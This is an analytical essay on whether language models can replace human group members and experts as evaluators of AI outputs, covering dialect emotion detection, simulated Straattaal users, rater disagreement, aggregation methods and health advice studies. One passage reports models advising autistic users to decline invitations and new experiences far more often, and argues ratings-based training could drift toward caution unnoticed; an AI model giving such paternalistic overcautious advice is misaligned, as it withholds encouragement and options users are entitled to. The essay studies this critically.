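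Two attempted remedies did little. The researchers gave the language models three worked examples, chosen because co-authors who did not speak the dialect had misread them, with explanations by co-authors who did. The explanations slightly lowered average performance. The researchers also tried Latimer, a version of GPT-4o mini with further training on oral histories and other community writing. It still wrongly detected anger 2.6 times as often in the dialect. A company therefore can't assume that a few notes from members will make a model judge as they do. Instruction from members may still be useful, since the test used only three examples and small models.

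### Models told to answer as members

If a model's default judgements resemble those of outsiders, an obvious remedy is to tell it to answer as a member. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*. Straattaal, or "street language", is a variety of Dutch that developed in mixed urban neighbourhoods and borrows words from Sranan, Moroccan languages, Papiamento and English. Native Dutch speakers rated Straattaal and Standard Dutch on 100-point scales, including one from negative to positive. Seven models, among them GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did the same task, sometimes with an instruction to respond as someone who does, or does not, consider themselves a Straattaal user.

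People rated Straattaal 44 points below Standard Dutch on average. The gap was about 21 points smaller among users of Straattaal than among non-users. When models answered as users and as non-users, the difference between the two groups was 68 points. The simulated users rated Straattaal above Standard Dutch, while the real users probably rated it about 30 points below, if the people in this comparison resembled the whole sample. The comparison included only 20 real users, so their figure is rough, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the human difference is about 6 to 36 points, well below the 68 points for models.

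On the other five scales, such as how strongly each variety suggests youth or a migrant background, real users and non-users did not differ significantly. Simulated users and non-users differed significantly on all five, each time in the opposite direction to the small difference among real people. For example, simulated users linked Straattaal to the Randstad, the urban west of the Netherlands, 41 points more strongly than simulated non-users did, while real users linked it there about 11 points less strongly than real non-users did.

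Plausibly, this happens because the instruction gives the model one fact about a person, and the model infers everything else from it. A real user of Straattaal has also been through Dutch schools, and may have absorbed the view that Straattaal is bad Dutch. Similarly, one speaker of African American English in the video experiment complained that the dialect assistant didn't seem to know "proper English". A designer who imagines a member as consistently proud of the dialect would not predict that complaint.

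It was also hard to establish who was a member. Oldenhof and colleagues asked people before and after the experiment whether they considered themselves users of Straattaal, and 21 of the 83 gave different answers. Some may have thought that saying yes would get them into the study, and others may have changed their minds when they saw the words. The instruction to the models doesn't allow for this uncertainty about membership.

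### Misportrayal and flattening

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, tested whether models simulating members of a group answer more like those members or like outsiders imitating them. They recruited 3,200 people across 16 identities, defined by race, gender, age and disability. Some answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they thought a member of another group would. The researchers then asked four models, including GPT-4, to speak from the perspective of each identity, and compared the models' answers with both sets of human answers.

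For some identities, the models sounded more like the imitators than like members of the group, which the researchers call misportrayal. When the question was what it is like to be a member of the group, this happened in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. Answering a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote that it could not fully see the images of crowds at the border. The researchers attribute misportrayal to how seldom online text states who wrote it. When a text does mention that somebody is blind, a sighted person may well have written it, so the model learns what others say about blind people. Consistent with this explanation, using names such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man" usually brought the models' answers closer to those of Black participants.

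The models' answers also varied less than people's, which the researchers call flattening. They drew 100 answers from each model for each identity and question, then sorted them into five categories. Answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to fall into only three. Models answering as non-binary people often mentioned the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored, whereas one real participant explained that he uses both "he" and "they". When the researchers increased the randomness of GPT-4's output, the text became gibberish before it became as varied as people's answers.

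Wang and colleagues blame the standard training objective for flattening and expect the problem to persist in newer models. That part of their argument is weaker than the finding. The objective, known as cross-entropy, penalizes a model according to how improbable it considered the text that actually came next. Suppose that 70 per cent of members would answer yes to a question and the model assigns yes a probability q. Its average penalty is

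−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 0.7. At q = 0.99 the penalty is more than twice as high. In principle, then, the objective rewards a model for reproducing the split. All four models had been through further training to make them useful in conversation, and the researchers themselves suspect that this made the GPT models especially flat. If later training is the cause, developers may be able to fix it. The four models date from 2023, so their exact scores say little about current systems, although the much newer models in the Straattaal study still got the contrast between members and outsiders wrong.

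Flattening makes a large simulated panel misleading. If the errors of any two simulated members have a correlation of ρ, then n of them carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, a panel of 100 is worth about two. A company could report that 1,000 simulated autistic workers had approved its conference advice, and have learned no more than it would from two.

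Wang and colleagues found no misportrayal on rating tasks, such as judging whether a message is toxic. They consider simulation more acceptable for these tasks, for example when labeling a dataset by hand would cost too much. But they attribute the result to identity making little difference to the answers on those tasks, whether people or models gave them. This makes the result less reassuring, because when members and outsiders answer alike, a model can't misrepresent members by sounding like an outsider, and the company could use outsiders instead.

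*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) proposes using simulated ratings to fill gaps where a dataset has few raters from some group. The paper reports that these ratings matched human ones "moderately well". However, a company with few raters from a group also has few real ratings to check the simulated ones against. The paper also gives a reason to doubt that demographic labels are the right input for a model. On ratings of conversations between doctors and patients, a version of Llama trained with descriptions of the raters did worse than a simple statistical method that used only the raters' other scores and not the text.

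### A test for stand-ins

A stand-in may still be good enough in some cases. In the study of authors' emotions, the language models' judgements were closer to the authors' own than those of people of the same age, gender and race, so it would be odd to insist on matched raters there just because they are human. Stand-ins can also spare members from reading abuse about themselves. But a company should have to show that its stand-in works for the particular group and kind of judgement, and the studies above suggest what to test.

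The right standard for checking a stand-in's answers depends on the question. If the question is whether advice humiliated the person who received it, the standard is that person's answer. If it is whether a picture of a festival offends believers, the standard is the views of a large and varied sample of them. Members' opinions are the wrong standard for whether a dose is correct, because a stand-in that reproduced them perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes.

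The natural benchmark for a stand-in is another member. A company could recruit a panel of members, use their verdicts as the answer key, and test how well the stand-in and members outside the panel predict those verdicts. If the stand-in does as well as a newly recruited member, replacing that member loses little accuracy. The stand-in should also meet a minimum standard, because the new member may predict the verdicts poorly. The emotion models would pass the comparison with matched raters, but an F1 of 0.40 is too low for a system that, say, decides which distressed users to refer to a counsellor.

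A stand-in can have high overall agreement with members without capturing where they differ from outsiders. In *ModelCitizens*, a stand-in that copied the outsiders' verdicts would have matched the members on 72.5 per cent of posts while getting every disputed post wrong. The company therefore needs to report results separately for items where members and outsiders disagree. It also needs to break results down by dialect and subgroup, since GPT-4o mini had the best overall score on the Los Angeles tweets but still greatly overestimated anger in African American English.

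The number of disputed items has to be large. Suppose that a new member matches the panel on 70 per cent of them, and the company wants to show that its stand-in is no more than five points worse. To have an 80 per cent chance of showing this for a stand-in that is exactly as good as the member, at the usual 5 per cent level, it needs about

(1.645 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05² ≈ 1,040

disputed items. Testing both on the same items would usually reduce the number, but a trial with 50 items could not settle the matter.

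Researchers should check the spread of a model's answers as well as the most common one. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) warns against replacing human raters in sensitive uses without checking that the model's distribution of answers matches theirs. If 30 per cent of autistic workers object to a tip, a simulated panel should object about 30 per cent of the time, and to roughly the same tips. Researchers should also check that the model matches members' answers better when told to answer as a member than it does without that instruction. If the model instead applies a rubric that members wrote, researchers should compare its scores with the scores those members would give.

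A stand-in that passes a test against members' judgements would still need retesting, because slang changes, groups change their minds about what offends them, and companies replace their models every few months. Someone would need to keep collecting fresh judgements from members, so a stand-in can reduce the number of members a company needs, but not to zero.

Even if a stand-in passed, that would justify using it only as a source of evidence. If members have a right to decide how an assistant describes them, correctly predicting their decision does not exercise that right for them. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that a reliable forecast of how people will vote is no reason to stop them voting. Members consulted by a company can also object to the question, ask what the product is for or change their minds after hearing one another, which they have no chance to do when a model predicts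 their ratings instead.

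## Disagreement within groups and within professions

A company that recruits real members, instead of predicting what they would say, still has to turn their answers into a verdict. Letting members judge doesn't settle what the company should do when half of them approve an output and half object. The same problem arises when experts judge. In several recent studies, panels were badly divided.

### Members on reclaimed slurs

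Some members of insulted groups have reclaimed the slurs against them, using the words among themselves to express pride or friendship. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, 21 people read social media posts containing a slur against their own group. Black raters read posts with the n-word, LGBTQ+ raters read posts with the f-word (an insult for gay men), and women read posts with the b-word. Each panel had six or nine members and read 100 posts. Among other things, raters said whether the slur was derogatory and whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech. They answered the second question twice, first supposing that the post's author belonged to the group, then supposing that the author did not.

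Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement among raters, was 0.15 for the f-word, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for the b-word, far below the 0.667 that social scientists want for even tentative conclusions. These figures match the average alphas across seven questions, some of which asked for fine distinctions, such as whether a slur expressed pride or camaraderie. On whether to report a post, alpha was a little higher in five of the six cases, between 0.17 and 0.25. It was −0.06 in the sixth, where raters imagined a non-Black person using the n-word.

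That last figure may not reflect much disagreement. Alpha falls to about zero when nearly everyone gives the same answer and the exceptions are scattered. If 95 per cent of answers are "report" and the rest fall at random, two raters agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or about 90 per cent, of the posts, yet alpha is 0. Something like this could have happened here, since both n-word raters who gave interviews thought only Black people should use the word.

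Some of the disagreement came from missing information. One reader took a post about wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, and another thought it was nonsense. But interviews with seven of the raters also found disagreements that more context would not resolve. One trans rater did not reclaim the f-word because they thought of it as belonging to gay men who are not trans. The study counted this rater as a member, but they considered themselves an outsider on this word.

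The panels were too small to show how opinion is divided among Black people, LGBTQ+ people or women in general. The researchers recruited raters through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, which are networks of people who work on AI, and gave them no training. They had no panel of outsiders, so the study does not show whether members disagree more than other people would. Reclaimed slurs may also be an unusually divisive subject, although autistic people disagree about how cautious the advice they get should be.

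The researchers say they did not seek a representative sample because they wanted to refute the idea that any sample can stand for a whole community, which has no single set of beliefs. This goes too far, because a community without a single opinion still has a distribution of opinions, and a good sample could estimate, for instance, that 30 per cent of members object to a post. But a few people who disagree are enough to show that members do not always agree, and these people disagreed even though they worked in the same field.

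### Psychiatrists and their average

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 responses from four language models, including GPT-5, to invented messages about mental health problems. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes reviewing the scales together and practising. Each then scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy, correctness and potential harm.

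The researchers calculated an intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the responses. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight factors, and researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. It was lowest for boundaries, or how clearly a response conveyed the limits of what an AI can do. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 on this factor, later explaining that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. In 163 of the 170 cases where this more lenient psychiatrist gave a 4, the strict one gave a 2, so averaging their scores produces a 3 that neither thought was right.

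Stanford's *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing*, a news story about the research, quotes Jafari's warning that averaging steers a model "toward no one's ideal at all". In an invented example of this, four psychiatrists rate three replies to someone who says life feels pointless, and a 4 means a reply is good enough to use. One reply gives a crisis line number and ends the conversation. Another keeps the person talking but gives no number. The third offers general sympathy and suggests seeing a professional.

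| | Number only | Keep talking | General sympathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two psychiatrists | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| The other two | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |

General sympathy has the highest average, although all four psychiatrists consider it inadequate and each prefers another reply. Pairwise comparisons would give a three-way tie.

A compromise can still be the right choice. If a rating of 1 means that a reply could get someone killed, and the company can use only one reply, it has good reason to pick the one that nobody rated 1. But somebody should make that choice knowingly. Jafari and colleagues call averaging a policy choice, because it determines which mistakes a system makes and who bears the risk.

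An average can also hide the fact that one rater largely decided the ranking, because raters who use more of the scale generally have more influence on it. The strict psychiatrist gave nearly every response a 2 for boundaries. Averaging those 2s with the lenient psychiatrist's 3s, 4s and 5s gives 2.5, 3 and 3.5, which keeps the lenient psychiatrist's order. A model trained to prefer higher-scoring responses would therefore learn very little from the strict psychiatrist.

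Jafari and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different clinical philosophies. One psychiatrist put safety first, another cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and the strict one emphasized cultural context. These explanations fit the boundary scores well. However, only one psychiatrist held each philosophy, and each described it after doing the ratings, so the study cannot distinguish a philosophy from a personal habit. The harm scores are also hard to interpret, because Jafari and colleagues say that 5 was the best score on every factor but later treat a high harm score as meaning more harm. If 5 was the best score, the psychiatrist they present as the most worried about harm was actually the least worried.

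The psychiatrists disagreed more about some of the most dangerous subjects. Their scores for responses about suicide differed from the panel's average by 0.60 points, compared with 0.46 for responses about ADHD. The difference is modest, but chance probably doesn't explain it (p = 0.02). Adding more psychiatrists may not reduce the disagreement. The researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a professional meeting, and Stanford reports that the group split almost evenly on safety, empathy and correctness. One eccentric rater is therefore unlikely to have produced the original result, although the group would also have split evenly if its members were guessing.

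### Physicians looking for errors

Experts also disagree about facts that a reference book could settle. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) had three physicians check ChatGPT's answers to 70 real questions about medication, most of them from staff at a German university hospital. The answers date from 2023 and are weak evidence about current chatbots, but the physicians' disagreement is still relevant. The physician with 1 year of experience found factual errors in 45.7 per cent of the answers, the one with 4 years in 32.9 per cent, and the one with 23 years in 55.7 per cent. The most experienced physician therefore found errors in at least 16 answers that the one with 4 years of experience did not flag.

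The three evaluators nevertheless agreed almost completely that other physicians' answers to the same questions were better than ChatGPT's (alpha 0.943, compared with 0.486 for whether an answer contained an error). Evaluators can therefore agree on an overall verdict while disagreeing about the reasons for it. But these evaluators had also written the study and could nearly always tell which answers came from the chatbot, so a shared low opinion of chatbots may have contributed to their agreement.

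Disagreement about factual errors calls for a different response, because a majority vote can miss real errors. One of ChatGPT's answers described Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. If only one of three physicians noticed, that physician was right and a majority vote would have missed the error. Suppose that each of three physicians independently catches 60 per cent of real errors. A majority catches only about 65 per cent of them, but at least one physician catches 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 per cent. Accepting every flag also lets in more false alarms, so someone needs to check each flag against a reliable source. A clearer definition of an error would also help, since the evaluators sometimes counted an omission as one.

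### Who gets onto the panel

Members of a panel may agree with each other and still disagree with the group they came from. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò describes a journalist, Helen, who offered to hand him a story because she had no idea what it was like to be Black. Táíwò is Black, but he is also a professor, and he had not grown up in the kind of poor neighbourhood Helen had in mind. He writes that if he had, they probably wouldn't have been on the phone together.

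He argues that people reach newsrooms, universities and other influential places by passing through filters such as immigration rules and schooling. His parents, for example, qualified to enter the United States as skilled workers, which helps to explain his education. The advantages that get some members of a group into these places also make their lives unlike those of the members who haven't got in. Outsiders who defer to the members they meet will therefore tend to defer to the more advantaged ones.

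AI companies use similar filters when they recruit raters online or through professional networks, as the reclaimed-slur researchers did. Suppose 10 per cent of a group have degrees but 90 per cent of its panel do, and 80 per cent of graduates approve an output while only 40 per cent of other members do. The panel's approval rate will be 76 per cent and the group's 44 per cent. A statistician could correct for this by giving non-graduates more weight, but on a panel of ten, the only non-graduate would then carry 90 per cent of it.

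Táíwò grants that deference is often better than what came before it, and that the member in the room may well know more than the others there. He objects to leaving the rest of the arrangement as it is. His example of an alternative is the campaign over the water supply in Flint, Michigan. After the city switched to a new source in 2014, residents noticed the water's colour and smell, but officials insisted it was safe. Residents recruited scientists with laboratories, gave their neighbours sampling kits and showed that the official report on lead was fraudulent. The emergency manager who oversaw the switch was African American, like many of the people it poisoned, so having a member in charge had not protected them.

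Bright (2024), in *Duboisian leadership through standpoint epistemology*, argues instead for deferring to the view that would win a vote among all the marginalized people whom the matter affects. On this account, a divided group still has a view, and its elite gets no extra votes. Milanovich (2025), in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, objects that counting beliefs leaves out the critical work of asking how society has shaped them. Bright distrusts requiring this work because academics may end up deciding which members have been critical enough.

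Both approaches have merit, but neither settles what to do when a panel splits 55 to 45. Bright relies on conditions like Condorcet's, which suit questions of fact better than questions such as whether a word offends. The outvoted members may also be people the rest of the group treats badly.

An evaluator cannot follow a rule of deferring to members when two members contradict each other. Tilton and Toole, in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Epistemology of Deference*, recommend giving members' testimony special weight and asking for the reasons behind it, rather than simply adopting it. An evaluator can still do this when members disagree, and their reasons may show that they had different situations in mind.

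### How sampling and aggregation pick a winner

An experiment with an earlier generation of models shows that which model is judged best depends heavily on who is asked. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of 21 language models from 1,500 people around the world. They then drew small panels from the American participants, identified the model each panel rated highest, and calculated how well that model would suit other Americans.

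Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that suited people badly. All-male panels tended to pick models that suited everyone else less well. Panels of 100 White people seemed to do better for the population as a whole than representative panels of the same size, but did worse for people who were not White. A likely explanation is that most of the population is White, so an all-White panel measures the majority's taste with less noise. A company that looked only at average satisfaction would have judged the all-White panel better.

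No model suited everybody. When Americans saw the most popular model's answer next to answers from three others, they chose it about 45 per cent of the time, well above the 25 per cent expected by chance but still less than half.

A panel can also look more united than it is when the answers it chooses between are all alike. For example, a member who wants a blunt answer cannot show it by choosing between two polite ones. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries varied substantially more than the responses of 21 language models.

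Developers who train on ratings have to decide how to combine them as well as whom to ask. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested both decisions. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to prompts about gender, and then trained seven language models on different selections of the ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. The way of combining the ratings made a bigger difference:

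| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each response | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's score | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues emphasize that keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53 per cent more than majority voting did. But averaging the ratings did nearly as well as keeping them all, so the results are much stronger evidence against majority votes and unanimity than against averages. Requiring unanimity would also leave little training data, because raters disagreed about roughly 85 per cent of the responses. Agreement on toxicity was limited within groups too, with an alpha between 0.33 and 0.44 among women, men, liberals, conservatives, and Black and White participants, so a panel drawn entirely from one of these groups would also have been divided.

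GPT-4o mini, another language model, scored models trained on White participants' ratings as more emotionally aware than models trained on Black participants' ratings. But Black participants had rated the original responses as more emotionally aware than White participants had, so the two groups may have different ideas of what emotional awareness is. The researchers would have had to ask Black users to find out which model served them better.

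### Keeping the spread

A divided panel still provides information as long as someone records the division, although critics of member panels sometimes conclude from such disagreement that members' ratings are useless. An output's average rating is 3 if all ten members give it a 3, but also if five give it a 1 and five give it a 5. The individual ratings show whether the panel found the output mediocre or whether half loved it and half were appalled, in which case the company might do best to offer two versions.

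Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their approach before they rate anything, and then keeping the scores for each approach separate. A crisis line could use the scores of psychiatrists whose approach suits its callers. The makers of a general chatbot have a harder problem, because they don't know whether the next user is idly curious or in danger. A company that records the spread of scores can see that it has a choice to make and estimate roughly how many people will dislike either option, but it can't use the spread to decide between them.

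### Noise or a lasting split

The spread is only worth keeping if it reflects more than carelessness. A simple way to check is to give raters some of the same items again a few weeks later, in a different order. Let D be the share of items on which two raters disagree, and s the share on which a rater contradicts her own earlier answer. If the answers are yes or no, and both raters make random slips equally often, the share of items on which their settled opinions differ is

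d = (D − s) / (1 − 2s).

Suppose two raters disagree on 40 per cent of items. If each contradicts herself on 10 per cent, d is 0.30/0.80, or 37.5 per cent, and most of the disagreement is real. If each contradicts herself on 35 per cent instead, d falls to 0.05/0.30, or about 17 per cent, and much of the disagreement is noise. Jafari and colleagues could not run this check because the psychiatrists rated each response only once. Scoring 36 of the 360 responses a second time would have added a tenth to each psychiatrist's work.

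Consistent raters may still be answering different questions. One of the psychiatrists pointed out that raters have to imagine who will receive a response, and may imagine different people. Researchers can specify such details and check whether raters then agree more. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* partly did this by telling raters whether to assume that a post's author was a member. Agreement on what to report stayed low under both assumptions, so uncertainty about the author's identity was not the main cause of the disagreement.

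A lasting split should also appear with new items and new people. If the raters who disagreed about the first 50 posts split the same way on the next 50, they are probably applying different standards. To test whether clinical philosophies explain the disagreement, researchers could recruit 20 psychiatrists who put safety first and 20 who emphasize cultural context, and see whether each group scores responses as the original psychiatrist with that philosophy did.

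Discussion can help identify disagreements that rest on a factual mistake, because these should disappear once someone supplies the fact. But people may also give way to a confident colleague, and arbitration can produce a single verdict without changing anyone's mind. Asking the raters again in private some weeks later would show whether they had been persuaded.

Even a genuine split may not be permanent. The women interviewed about the b-word said that older speakers mostly use it as an insult, while younger ones are more likely to use it in its reclaimed sense. If they are right, and a panel of women splits by age today, a new panel in twenty years may give a different verdict, even if no individual woman changes her mind, because younger women will have replaced older ones.

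## Whether members' approval tracks their interests

Members of a group can agree about an output and still be wrong about whether it is good for them. Nine of the 11 autistic workers whom Jang and colleagues studied preferred a chatbot's advice to a human adviser's, and nine wanted to keep using the chatbot. A counsellor who coaches autistic job-seekers then read the conversations and thought some of the advice could get people into trouble.

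### Eleven workers and a job coach

Each worker spent about an hour typing questions about communication at work to two advisers, Paprika and Pepper. Paprika was GPT-4, with instructions to be brief and conversational. Pepper was a graduate student with three years of work experience. The researchers presented both as chatbots so that participants could criticize them freely. Participants talked to each adviser twice, for up to ten minutes, and rated every conversation on four scales from 1 to 7:

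| | GPT-4 | Human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 5.75 | 4.20 |
| Understanding of the user | 6.05 | 4.75 |
| Intention to use it again | 6.00 | 4.35 |
| Dependability | 5.55 | 4.40 |

Many of their reasons had more to do with how the advice was given than with what it said. Nine participants liked the clear layout, seven the speed and six the privacy. GPT-4 tended to guess at a user's circumstances and answer at once, whereas the student often asked questions first. Seven participants found the extra questions off-putting, while four worried that GPT-4's guesses made its advice less relevant to them.

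The coach, who directs a job-training programme for autistic students, spent two and a half hours on the transcripts. She often found GPT-4's advice close to her own, and she called a suggestion to keep written records of a dispute with a supervisor "perfect". But she had several objections:

- GPT-4 told users to be approachable without explaining how. Non-autistic people would take this to include eye contact, which can be hard for autistic people.
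- It encouraged users to embrace their unique qualities, although many autistic people have found that doing so causes them problems.
- It told a veterinary assistant always to put the patient's well-being and satisfaction first, which could push her to overwork.
- It assumed that difficult conversations would go well. A worker who followed its advice on asking for accommodations would be unprepared if her supervisor refused.

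The coach considered the student's answers satisfactory, without reservations. But before the study, the student had asked a practitioner, apparently the same coach, how to support a neurodivergent colleague, so the coach may have been partly approving her own advice.

On one reading, the workers didn't notice that the advice was bad. They rated each conversation as soon as it ended, before trying any of the advice. They could judge the layout and courtesy right away, but not how a supervisor would respond. The coach had seen what happens to people who act on similar advice, so the workers' high ratings may mainly show that the conversations were pleasant.

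Jang and colleagues develop another reading, in which the coach applied non-autistic norms. They associate her profession with the medical model of disability, which treats autism as a set of problems for the individual to manage. A coach who thinks this way will encourage clients to adapt to existing workplaces, sometimes against the clients' inclinations. The participants wanted help with an unfamiliar world from something that understood their point of view.

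That reading fits the coach's profession better than it fits her objections. She criticized GPT-4 for assuming that its users were not autistic and for taking the employer's side. Only her doubt about embracing one's unique qualities resembles a demand for conformity, and it was a prediction about consequences. A worker could accept that prediction and still decide that being herself was worth the consequences.

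The workers and the coach also compared GPT-4 with different alternatives, so both verdicts could be correct. Five participants said they had nowhere to turn for help with communication at work, and one had stopped asking her husband because his reactions were "pretty hurtful". For someone in that position, even mediocre advice can be an improvement, and a high rating is accurate if it means "better than what I have now". The coach was comparing GPT-4 with the advice a trained professional would give, which most autistic workers cannot get.

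The study had 11 workers and one coach, too few to show how much each explanation contributes. The explanations all predict high ratings from the workers and lower ones from the coach. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to find out what happened to people who followed the advice.

### Advice to stay at home

A later study suggests that the conflict between caution and self-expression also exists among autistic people. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, tested how six language models change their advice when a user mentions being autistic. They wrote a dilemma for each of 12 stereotypes of autistic people. In the dilemma about introversion, for example, a user who feels drained after work asks whether to join colleagues for drinks or go home and rest. The models then wrote variations, for a total of 120 dilemmas per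 stereotype.

Every model answered every dilemma ten times in each of four conditions: the user made a statement such as "I am autistic," made no such statement, claimed to have the stereotyped trait, or claimed to have the opposite trait. This produced about 345,000 responses.

Mentioning autism greatly changed some kinds of advice. Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended declining a social invitation in 892 of 1,200 answers to autistic users, and in 186 of 1,200 when the user didn't mention autism. On average, the six models advised declining about 2.4 times as often when the user mentioned autism. Most also steered autistic users away from dates, confrontations and new experiences. Mentioning autism made little difference to advice on other subjects, such as whether to tell a friend an unwelcome truth.

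For the study, an autistic researcher interviewed 11 autistic adults about examples of AI advice. One interviewee was furious that a model had discouraged a user from asking somebody out, while another thought the advice made sense in that situation. One was grateful for caution because she did not want to be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout". Another said of the same caution, "it's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." Some interviewees welcomed cautious advice in one scenario and found it patronizing in another.

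The percentages alone don't show that the models gave bad advice, since nobody knows how many invitations a tired autistic person should decline. If autistic people find after-work drinks more exhausting on average, some difference in the advice is appropriate. Wohn and colleagues point out that users who mention autism presumably expect it to affect the answer. They also forced the models to choose between two options, which interviewees found unrealistic, and the models are no longer current. Still, recommending that the user stay at home in about three cases out of four takes little account of differences between autistic people.

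Users' ratings are particularly unlikely to reveal that a model is too cautious. Someone who follows bad advice to go to a party learns that evening that it was bad, but if she is wrongly advised to stay at home, she has a quiet night and never learns that she would have enjoyed the party. She may rate the advice to stay at home highly both before and after following it. A company that trained its model on such ratings could therefore make it more and more cautious without receiving any complaints.

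Interviewees also viewed a model's recommendations more favourably after reading its explanation. Many who first saw only a chart of the recommendations assumed that the reasoning behind them was biased or condescending. One changed her mind after reading that the model had recommended the safer option for the user's comfort. But the advice had not changed, and a model's explanation is not a reliable account of what caused its recommendation. She may have been reassured by the explanation without learning anything about the advice, though it is also possible that she did learn something.

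### Health questions with a known answer

Researchers can study the link between approval and quality more directly in medicine, where they can often establish the right answer. Participants in these studies were patients or lay users, who are a group only in a loose sense because they share mostly a lack of medical training, rather than a culture or experience that gives them special insight into the answers. The results are relevant to autistic workers or speakers of a dialect when they too have to judge something they cannot check.

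Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions from a telemedicine site and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer them. Four physicians judged whether each answer was accurate. The researchers then ran three experiments with 100 lay people each. In one of them, participants rated answers from doctors and from GPT-3 without knowing who or what had written them:

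| | Called valid | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Would follow the advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' answers | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

The low-accuracy answers scored slightly above the doctors' on all three measures, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The paper's title is strong for a result so close to a tie. An answer counted as low-accuracy even if three physicians said "maybe" to its accuracy and the fourth said "yes", so some of these answers may have contained no definite mistake. Participants gave the accurate GPT-3 answers somewhat higher ratings than the low-accuracy ones. They also found the doctors' answers harder to understand, which probably lowered the doctors' scores.

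Experts' approval, like lay people's, can depend on something other than the quality of an answer. Physicians who knew which answers came from GPT-3 rated them well below the doctors' answers, while physicians who did not know rated the two about equally. Different physicians did the two sets of ratings, so some of this difference may reflect how strict each physician was.

A trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues measured what people did with AI advice as well as what they thought of it (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026). The researchers gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. In one, a student develops a very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers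 randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was usually a search engine.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time. People who used the same models did so less than 34.5 per cent of the time. The control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action. Yet people who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes.

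That preference is understandable, because each participant tried only one method and couldn't compare the results. Two people using GPT-4o described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which are signs of bleeding around the brain. One mentioned that the pain had come on suddenly and was correctly told to seek emergency care. The other was told to lie down in a dark room, which wouldn't have looked wrong to someone who didn't know the signs. However, users of the other two models were no more likely than the control group to recommend language models. Participants were also more confident on average when they were right, so their impressions were somewhat informative. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details.

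### Persuasive explanations

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, examined what happens when an AI system explains itself. They had 623 lay people look at 12 photographs each and decide whether they showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. An AI classifier helped, and the researchers chose the photographs so that it was right about ten and wrong about two. Some participants saw only its verdict and how confident it was. Others also read an explanation that a language model had written. The table shows the change in participants' accuracy, in percentage points:

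| | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Verdict with written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

An article by the lead author's department at Columbia University, Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, reports his warning that good prose can win people over to an answer even though it does nothing for the answer's accuracy. The figures support him, but they also show that the explanations did more good than harm overall because the AI was usually right. If the effects stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, an explanation would be better than a bare verdict whenever the AI's accuracy p satisfied

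(13.4 − 8.6)p > (21.1 − 14.6)(1 − p),

which works out at p above about 58 per cent. Participants averaged 76 per cent with the AI's help and would have scored 83 per cent by copying it every time. On this task, then, trusting the AI was a sensible policy even for people who could not tell when it was wrong. It would be a worse policy if the AI's mistakes were mostly missed melanomas, because mistaking a cancer for a mole costs far more than the reverse.

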